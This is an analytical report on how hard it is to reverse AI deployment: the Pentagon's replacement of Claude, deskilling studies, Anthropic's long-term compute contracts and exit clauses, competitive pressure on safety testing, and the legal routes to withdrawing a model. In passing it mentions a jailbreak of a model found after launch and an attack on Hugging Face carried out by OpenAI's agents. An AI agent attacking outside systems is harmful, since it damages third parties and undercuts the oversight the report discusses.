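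Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude with no operational impact and that users now chose among several models (Stan 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Both men have a strong interest in saying so. Two weeks after Sankar's interview, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement. They also wrote that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, but the reports they link to for this claim are from March.

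An official complained to Vincent anonymously in September that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude, which the official paid for personally. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, which did not let users build agents or connect the models to other software. This is one person's impression, and it compares a home computer with a government portal rather than the same office before and after the ban. But it shows that an organisation can have good models and still lack the agents and software connections that make them productive.

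The removal may not be complete or permanent either. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Anthropic's legal challenge also continues. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to hear the case again. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so. If Anthropic wins, agencies and contractors may have to undo some of the removal work they have just done.

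### What the Pentagon case cannot show

Rival suppliers were unusually ready to replace Anthropic. The Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in the summer of 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026), and OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban. A hospital or a small government agency could not expect several of the world's largest technology companies to compete to replace its supplier.

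The government removed Claude because of a political dispute over who sets the rules for military AI, not because the model had failed. A federal judge in San Francisco found the Pentagon's actions retaliatory, while the appeals court rejected that claim. Either way, the military could keep using Claude in a war while it looked for substitutes. If the model had been giving dangerously wrong answers, the Pentagon would have had to stop using it at once and manage without it for months. But staff might have cooperated faster with an order to remove a model they knew was dangerous than with one they thought was "stupid", as one contractor put it.

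Also, Claude had been on classified networks for little more than a year, and according to Kahn, the military used it mostly as a chatbot. A model that had run agents for five years could be much harder to remove.

Nobody outside the government can work out the reversal cost, because the Pentagon has not published the full figure and the official who described its tests declined to share any measurements. The case gives a fairly good estimate of the reversal time, some idea of who bore the disruption, and very little information about how much worse the work became during the transition.

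### Evidence that people lose skills

The best-known study of skill loss after using AI is about colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel that looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used the tool. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

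The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

The fall has other possible explanations besides lost skill. The study was observational and compared different patients in the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired. Even with the tool, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Heavier workloads or a change in the patients therefore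 probably explain at least part of the fall.

The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without the tool. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to withdraw an AI tool, because attention might recover in days, while a lost skill might take months of practice to regain. The study did not measure how quickly performance recovers after the tool is permanently withdrawn.

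Aviation has a long history of automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with some of its automatic systems turned off. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practised. Many had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If office work is similar, a clerk who returns to a manual process may remember which forms to use but be slower to notice that a claim looks wrong.

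People who start work after a model arrives may never learn the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in research at Anthropic, randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, developers who had used the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. Those with the assistant finished only about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The study covered a single short task, so it doesn't show what happens over a career, but random assignment makes it better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study.

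Staff turnover can remove manual skill from an organisation even if no individual forgets anything. Suppose 15% of an office's staff leave each year, everyone is equally likely to leave, and recruits learn the work only with the model. After five years, 44% of the staff will ever have done the work without the model.

### Companies that brought people back

Some companies have reversed decisions to replace staff with AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed this and took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not properly considered whether it needed the jobs, and let the staff keep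 them.

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the assistant's first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human.

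The bank's reversal was quick and probably cheap because most of the staff were still there, so it only had to cancel a decision. Klarna had to find and train new staff more than a year later, and it reversed only part of its original decision, since it kept its assistant for most chats. An organisation that keeps experienced staff through the first months of an AI system is paying for a fallback, and it can compare that expense with the cost of rehiring.

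These two cases cannot show how often replacing staff with AI goes wrong. Reporters cover union disputes and chief executives' changes of mind, but they may not cover a company that replaces its staff successfully or quietly rehires a few of them.

### Evidence that switching is easy

Other parts of the US government stopped using Anthropic's products much faster than the Pentagon did. Within days of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing agency announced they were ending their use, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026). The State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within about two weeks. It told employees who had built custom assistants on Claude to move to another approved model by 6 March, one week after the order.

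Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the quick switch replaced a model with training data up to June 2025 with one whose data ended in May 2024. Diplomats asking about recent events would have noticed the missing 13 months. But the service kept running, which suggests that a chatbot is fairly easy to move to another model when an approved substitute exists and few other systems depend on the chatbot.

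Businesses often switch models too, as Marshall's survey found, although most of the swaps it covered took weeks. Many changes also don't involve a new supplier. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 66% of companies had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier in the past year, and only 11% had changed supplier. The 11% figure is weak evidence of lock-in, because some of the companies that stayed were probably satisfied. Still, frequent upgrades are not much of a guide to how easily a company could leave its supplier.

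AI may itself make switching take less work, because coding agents can do much of the rewriting. In 2025 Airbnb reported that it had used language models to convert nearly 3,500 software test files in six weeks, a job it had expected to take a year and a half by hand. Google described 39 code migrations in which AI wrote about three-quarters of the code changes, and the developers estimated that AI had halved the time they needed. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the savings today are probably larger.

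These savings apply mainly to prompts, software links and workflows. Suppose a migration takes three months of engineering and six of approval and retraining. If agents do the engineering in a quarter of the time, the migration still takes six and three-quarter months. Faster engineering may also encourage an organisation to build more workflows around its model, which leaves more to test when it switches. And the agents may come from the supplier it is leaving. The Pentagon's developers had relied widely on Claude Code, so the ban took away a tool that could have helped them comply with it.

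Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier can fall behind. With several approved models, the Pentagon should find the next removal easier, provided that staff use the alternatives often enough to keep their prompts and workflows working. Even approved suppliers can take a long time to become usable substitutes. GenAI.mil offered Gemini for months before adding ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). When customers can leave more easily, suppliers that have committed to years of payments for computing power face more risk.

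## Long-term contracts for computing power

Anthropic has agreed to pay for computing power until 2045, but many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. The details became public in its application to list its shares, which it filed on 26 October 2026 and amended on 2 November (*Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and 10 November. According to the newest figures, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), its purchase and lease obligations total $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and the infrastructure behind it. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

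According to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, Anthropic took on about $47 billion of these obligations a month, at a time when demand for its products had surprised the company.

The first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace, about $68 billion. After that, the bills average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its share sale in November raised about $81.3 billion, according to the industry analyst Nick Patience, though some of that may have gone to existing shareholders. The company can probably pay the bills for a year or two even if growth disappoints, but it cannot pay them through 2030 without far more revenue.

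Anthropic's revenue is much less certain than its computing bills. Sebastian Herrera and Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. At the end of June, Anthropic had contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it had not yet delivered, less than a sixth of the first year's computing bill. It now offers lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would pass some of its lock-in on to them.

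In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a company that reserves too little computing capacity loses customers to rivals, while one that reserves too much may be unable to pay for it. He said Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts so that it could still meet its obligations in a bad year. Anthropic has since signed its current contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceX, so it is hard to know whether it could pay for its present commitments at that level of growth.

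### How the contracts work

Much of the money is for reserved cloud capacity. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, a customer owes a minimum amount whether or not it uses the machines. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes three large contracts with such minimums. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. Anthropic can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. The Microsoft contract covers capacity in blocks, and Anthropic can also cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. This protects Anthropic if Microsoft is late, but not if Anthropic's own demand falls.

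A lease gives the customer particular chips or a particular building for a fixed period. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by 30 June Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. In the first half of the year it spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment. Other companies buy the chips and put up the buildings, and they can borrow the money because Anthropic has promised to pay. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. If its plans changed, it would still have any data centres it owned.

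A chip order can commit the buyer to hardware that hasn't been made yet, and somebody has to finance its production. The Information reported an $18 billion financing problem in OpenAI's chip deal with Broadcom. Broadcom would not finance the chips' production until Microsoft agreed to buy roughly 40% of them. That condition protects Broadcom if OpenAI cannot pay, because a richer company will have promised to buy a large share.

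A more complicated arrangement uses a company that exists only to borrow money, buy chips and lease them out. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such company, AI XPV Platform, which buys AI chips designed by Google and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Investors have committed to lend it $34.5 billion, in about 16 stages as the chips arrive, and Anthropic's lease payments repay them. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which benefits commercially when more of these chips go into use, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. "Senior" lenders, who are owed up to $30 billion, are repaid first, and Broadcom makes up any shortfall in their share, up to about $29 billion. "Junior" lenders, who are owed up to $4.5 billion, have no such guarantee and receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the senior lenders.

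Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the full $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the chips sold for $20 billion. The senior lenders would receive all of that, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $10 billion they were owed, and the junior lenders would lose everything. If the chips sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the junior lenders would lose $2.5 billion.

Data centres use a similar arrangement. At Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf has to finish the buildings, which Fluidstack then rents for ten years. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the capacity. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google can take over the lease or make a payment towards the project's debt. Epoch AI counts about $15.2 billion of construction debt across this and four similar sites. Lenders provided that money before the buildings existed.

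Power contracts can last even longer. Some of Anthropic's run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. An electricity company may have to build new lines and substations for a data centre, and its other customers may end up paying for them if the data centre leaves. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator approved rules to limit this risk at AEP Ohio, a large electricity company. The company's large new data centre customers must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, and must pay a fee if they leave early.

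The table shows who usually bears the loss, although individual contracts differ.

| Commitment | The AI company needs less but can still pay | The AI company cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved cloud capacity | The AI company, up to the contract's minimum | The cloud company, which has to find other customers |
| Chip order | The AI company once the order is binding, less whatever it gets by reselling the chips | The manufacturer, or whoever financed production |
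| Chip lease through a borrowing company | The AI company, until the lease ends | Lenders without a guarantee, then the guarantor up to its limit, then the other lenders |
| Data centre lease | The AI company, or the firm it rents through | That firm, then any guarantor, then the building's owner and its lenders |
| Construction contract | The tenant once it has the building; the developer for delays and extra costs before that | The developer and its lenders |
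| Power contract | The AI company or the data centre's owner, up to the contract's minimum | The owner, the electricity company and possibly its other customers |

A pause in developing new models would affect a company differently from a fall in demand, because it would still have customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. A pause would therefore free a great deal of capacity, but Anthropic could use some of it to serve customers who want more. In a November survey that Patience cites, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. Anthropic could also use the machines for safety research,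 as the developer does in Gan's scenario.

A short pause by one company might therefore waste little computing power. If every leading developer paused at once, far more capacity would be free, and they could not easily rent it to one another. They would still have to pay for it, which may also affect how willing they are to release models.

### What Anthropic can cancel

In the 2 November filing, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in obligations was conditional or could be terminated. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) adds that these obligations made up only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due in the first year. They do not seem to include Anthropic's SpaceX contracts, which alone would cost far more than $4.3 billion in that time.

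Anthropic cannot cancel a quarter of its obligations whenever it likes, because many of the conditions concern the supplier, which may still need to raise money, find a building or get official approval. Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a data centre. Up to $44.6 billion with another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale had not found by 19 November. Anthropic could leave these contracts if the suppliers fail to meet the conditions, but it would have to find the capacity elsewhere if it still needed it.

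According to the filing's risk factors, suppliers that lose their financing may deliver late, charge more or deliver nothing. In August, Epoch AI concluded from deals like AI XPV Platform's that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. By November, conditions had worsened for smaller suppliers. Patience reports that unsecured bonds from CoreWeave, one of the best-known, were yielding about 15%, and that Nvidia had said it would be selective about supporting such companies. Elon Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped financing companies that depend on AI data centres, although his company SpaceX competes with them.

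### The SpaceX exit clause

Leaving a contract can cost far less than the contract's total value. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent chips at SpaceX's Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

Under those terms, the 30 months from December 2026 would cost $37.5 billion. If Anthropic gave notice at the start of December, it would have to pay for only about three more months, or $3.75 billion. The full sum is ten times as large because 30 months would remain and the notice period is three months. With a year left, it would be four times as large.

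The two companies have since changed the terms:

| When the terms became public | Maximum total | Monthly price at full capacity | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June 2026 | About $45 billion | $1.25 billion | 90 days' notice, after an initial three months |
| September 2026 | $84.5 billion | Not reported | 90 days' notice for most of the contract |
| October 2026 | $120.5 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

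The May version, which Willison (2026) quoted from SpaceX's filing, did not mention the initial three months. 龙 attributes the September figure to Reuters in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍*. Anthropic's 10 November filing repeats the October terms, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

Anthropic now has two agreements with SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, calculates that Anthropic could leave one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May. Counting from December, it would therefore owe at least four to six months' payments, or $12.4 billion to $18.6 billion, depending on how the monthly price is split between the agreements. Thirty months at the new price would cost $93 billion, which is 5 to 7.5 times that minimum. Once both initial periods are over, the minimum will fall to about $9.3 billion.

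Under the June terms, Anthropic could have left the contract by early November 2026. By October, it had agreed to a later exit as it bought more capacity, which made the contract harder to leave.

Anthropic can use the machines during the notice period, so only the part of these sums spent on capacity it doesn't need counts as a reversal cost. But if it still needs computing power, it also has to move the work elsewhere. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion under the old terms, including duplicate capacity and reorganising Anthropic's systems. That is about as much as the payments during the notice period.

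SpaceX could also cause the emergency, since it has the same right to leave the contract. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The clause therefore makes the contract cheaper for Anthropic to reverse but Anthropic's supply of computing power less secure.

Anthropic's departure would be costly for SpaceX too. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). SpaceX told the US financial regulator that it could easily find other customers because computing power for frontier AI is scarce. That is plausible if Anthropic leaves for a better price, but if it leaves because demand for AI has collapsed, every supplier will be looking for customers at the same time. Anthropic would lose less by leaving than the $37.5 billion in the May example, but SpaceX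 may bear some of the difference.

### The price of flexibility

Contracts that are easy to leave usually cost more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5 billion of short-term computing power, which it said cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under multi-year contracts, though it did not say how much more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company named the short-term computing power as one of two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss that quarter, along with charges for matching employees' donations.

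The extra cost is worthwhile only if the buyer is likely enough to leave early. Suppose a three-year contract costs 100 a year, and renting the same machines one year at a time costs 130. The contract costs 300 even if the buyer leaves early. Renting year by year costs 390 if the buyer needs all three years, but only 130 if it needs one. Renting year by year is cheaper on average only if the chance of leaving after the first year is above about 35%.

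Suppose a buyer with the long contract could sublet the two unwanted years at half price. Renting would then be cheaper only if the chance of leaving was above about 56%, so a buyer that can resell capacity has less need for an exit clause. But a fall in demand across the industry would also reduce the resale price, making the exit clause more valuable just when the buyer wanted to leave.

For part of its capacity, Anthropic also keeps some choices open by securing the data centre early and postponing the chip order until it knows better what it needs. This is sensible because a building with enough power takes a long time to arrange, and a chip ordered later will probably be better. Anthropic still has to pay for the building even if it never needs the chips.

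### OpenAI and other contracts that changed

Headline totals for OpenAI are hard to interpret because they mix contracts with plans. In November 2025, Sam Altman put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, including roughly $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and the larger one probably included projects that OpenAI had announced but was not yet obliged to pay for, so the difference does not show that OpenAI cancelled $800 billion of contracts. In September 2026, 华尔街见闻, the Chinese news site that published 龙's article, still placed OpenAI ahead of Anthropic's $517 billion in a headline.

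The clearest example of a large company giving up capacity is Microsoft in early 2025. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had cancelled leases in the United States for a couple of hundred megawatts of data centre capacity. They later reported that it had abandoned projects in the United States and Europe that would have used about 2 gigawatts, and that Google and Meta had taken over some of the capacity. Microsoft did not publish what it paid to leave. The cost was probably modest where the data centres had not been built and another company wanted the space. Leaving a finished data centre when no other company wants more capacity would probably cost more.

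### Chips, buildings and power lines

A company can reassign chips very quickly. By May 2026, SpaceX had more computing power than its chatbot, Grok, could use (Fortune, 2026). It rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, which expected access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month" (Axios, *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026). Anthropic used the chips where they were, along with the building's power and cooling. Selling chips to a buyer who wants them elsewhere would take longer. Google's chips may also be harder to sell than Nvidia's, because fewer companies have software that runs well on them.

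Chips are easy to reassign, but they can lose value faster than the buyer repays the loan for them. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to buy chips and repays it evenly over five years, while the chips lose half their value every two years. After two years, the company owes $6 billion but can sell the chips for only $5 billion. The resale price could be higher if computing power is scarce, or lower if a much better chip comes out.

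Buildings and grid connections are much harder to physically undo, but they may hold their value better. Epoch AI points out that large power connections and the right permits are scarce, so a site that has them is very different from empty land. If one AI company leaves, the next may pay well for the site. The owner will lose most if demand falls everywhere, or if the building is remote and unsuitable for other work. In either case, the power lines, the substation and the effects on the surrounding land remain.

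A company can also end up making new commitments because these contracts differ in length. Anthropic leases chips for five years, but Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner runs for ten, and TeraWulf has signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If a company puts chips on a five-year lease into a building on a ten-year lease, it can return the chips after five years but still owes five more years of rent. It then has to find another tenant, pay for an empty building or order new chips. Ordering new chips may well be the cheapest choice, even for a company that would not have chosen to rent the building again.

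## Why deployment is decided quickly and withdrawal slowly

A company can release a model as soon as its own managers agree. A withdrawal often begins with an outsider, such as a researcher or a government, who wants the company to give up a model it would rather keep. The two sides then have to agree on what went wrong and how serious it is, and the company expects to lose money and customers if it withdraws the model.

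### The pace of releases

Anthropic gave its first Mythos model to 12 partner organisations in April 2026 (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026) and launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two months later. OpenAI's flagship model in mid-June was GPT-5.5, and by the end of the month the company was offering GPT-5.6 to selected partners. At this pace, outside tests go out of date quickly. AISI published its cybersecurity tests of GLM-5.2 in July, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 4 September.

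The US government does not require a minimum testing period. An executive order that President Trump signed in June lets developers offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, but Sobhan notes that this is voluntary. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times about the launch of Fable 5 and that the government did not object. Because the system is voluntary, a release goes ahead when officials have doubts but don't raise them.

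The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5 before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Amazon's researchers had found their jailbreak by the second day after launch. Public use exceeds the hours of testing almost immediately. If 100 million people each use a model for one minute, that adds up to about 1.7 million hours. Few are looking for flaws, but some will try things that no tester thought of. A longer test period would catch more problems, but it could not match that variety.

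### The race argument

Competition gives developers a reason to cut testing short. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) states that competition pushes AI companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work, though it cites other research for this claim and does not test it. The argument is that a developer that waits bears all the losses from waiting but receives only part of the safety benefit.

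Suppose two developers have similar models that each need three more months of safety work. If only one developer releases early, it takes business worth 20 from the other. Each early release also causes expected harm of 100. Each developer bears 6 of this, through lawsuits and damage to the whole industry's reputation, and the public bears the other 88. The table shows the result for one developer.

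| | The other developer waits | The other developer releases early |
|---|---|---|
| This developer waits | 0 | −26 |
| This developer releases early | 14 | −12 |

Each of the two developers is better off by 14 if it releases early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and lose 12 each, although both would have preferred to wait together. A developer that waited alone would prevent harm of 100, but it would save itself only 6 and lose 20 in business to its rival.

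The race ends if each developer bears more than 20 of the harm from its own release, and legal liability could help bring that about. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which may be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat owner breached the duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not defend a rushed test by showing that its rivals rushed theirs.

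Some evidence suggests that AI companies are in a race. Some of their chief executives have said they support slowing development so that safety measures can catch up (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). We would expect this from people who would like everyone to wait but will not wait alone, although saying so requires little of them. But OpenAI said in September that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and it cancelled its release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By September it was facing a lawsuit from Florida and criticism over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so it may have expected to bear more of the consequences of another failure.

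### What slows a withdrawal

The people who can order a withdrawal may be among the last to hear of a problem. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

Once they do hear, they have to persuade the developer. Before a launch, a careful company asks whether the model is safe enough to release, but afterwards anyone who wants it withdrawn has to show that it is dangerous enough to remove. Ambiguous evidence that might have delayed the launch may not be enough. According to Axios' Anthropic source, the government telephoned at 1 pm on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. On this account, both models were still running when the deadline passed, and the formal letter arrived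 almost three hours after that.

Managers may also be reluctant to abandon a model that cost a great deal to build. Money that can't be recovered is a sunk cost and shouldn't influence later decisions. Suppose a developer has spent $500 million on a model, and keeping it in use would earn another $50 million but lead to $80 million in expected claims because of a newly discovered flaw. The developer should withdraw the model, because the $500 million is gone either way. Computing bills it must pay in any case are also irrelevant, unless it couldn't pay them without the model's revenue. Outsiders can seldom tell whether sunk costs delayed a particular withdrawal, and Anthropic defended Fable 5 on technical grounds.

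A better reason to hesitate is that customers depend on the model. After the suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check things such as promises to their own customers, limits on how they may handle data, and industry rules before sending their work to another model (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). A developer that withdraws a model without warning makes thousands of companies do these checks at once.

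The race argument also applies to a model already on sale, because its developer fears losing ground by withdrawing it. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and was preparing to list its shares when the government asked it to withdraw its best models. Herrera and Nolan called the export controls an "existential threat" to the company. That looks exaggerated in hindsight, since by November most companies using Claude were complaining of too little capacity. But Anthropic could not know in June that Fable 5 would return so soon.

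### How the commitments reinforce one another

A developer's commitments can make one another harder to reverse. The developer needs revenue to pay its fixed computing bills, which encourages it to release models. Customers come to depend on those models, and serving them requires more computing power.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed computing bills require revenue | Anthropic cannot pay its bills through 2030 without far more revenue than it has now | Documented |
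| The need for revenue speeds up releases | Plausible, but competition and research progress also affect when a developer releases a model | Inferred |
| Releases create dependants | The Pentagon's staff and suppliers built prompts, workflows and agents on Claude | Documented |
| Dependants slow down withdrawal | Users' objections kept GPT-4o available for another six months, and the Pentagon needed seven to remove Claude | Documented for these two cases |
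| More use leads to more computing contracts | Anthropic signed contracts at a very high rate when demand surprised it | Documented for one company, though the cause is partly inferred |

The second link is the weakest. Computing bills give a company a reason to keep selling something, but not necessarily the model with the problem. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it could still sell Opus 4.8. The pressure to keep selling a flawed model would be much stronger if the flaw affected all of the company's models, or if customers stayed only for the newest one. The pressure is also weaker for models with published weights, which people can use without paying the developer.

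### Who can order a withdrawal

Several authorities can restrict or withdraw a model, but the tests they apply and the time they need are very different.

| Who | Test | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own judgement, within its contracts | Under five hours for Fable 5 after the directive arrived |
| A cloud company | Its contract with the developer; it controls only the copies it hosts | Probably hours once it decides |
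| The US Commerce Department | A national security reason to require an export licence | The same day, in June 2026 |
| The European Commission | A breach of the AI Act or a serious systemic risk | Probably weeks or months, because talks usually come first |
| A US state | A court must accept that the company broke the law | Months; Florida's request from September was still pending in mid-November |
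| A private group | The same as for a state | Probably months or years, unless a judge grants an emergency order |

Amazon's role in June shows why a cloud company might choose not to withdraw a model itself. Amazon hosted Fable 5 and could presumably have stopped offering it, but customers could still have used it through Anthropic. Amazon took the matter to Anthropic and then to the government, which had power over every copy. Amazon also had money at stake on both sides, having invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

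**US export controls.** The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that new regulations normally involve. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict chip exports to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

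According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited two legal provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. But the order covered all foreign nationals except lawful US residents, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

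The main legal question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States has exported it to that person's country. But someone who uses a hosted model never sees its weights or code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could argue that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests it could also argue that some answers, such as help with a cyberattack, might be controlled technology themselves. That argument would support blocking those answers more easily than blocking a whole model. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers doubted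 whether existing law covered it.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal authority plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls.

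Even if the order was lawful, export controls are a poor tool for withdrawing a dangerous model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, but a developer that could might keep serving Americans, including criminals. The rules also exempt widely published software, so they would probably do little to restrict an open-weight model.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission says its first choice is informal compliance talks. If those fail, its AI Office can begin a formal dialogue, in which the developer may offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually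 Have?* describes withdrawal as the most extreme measure.

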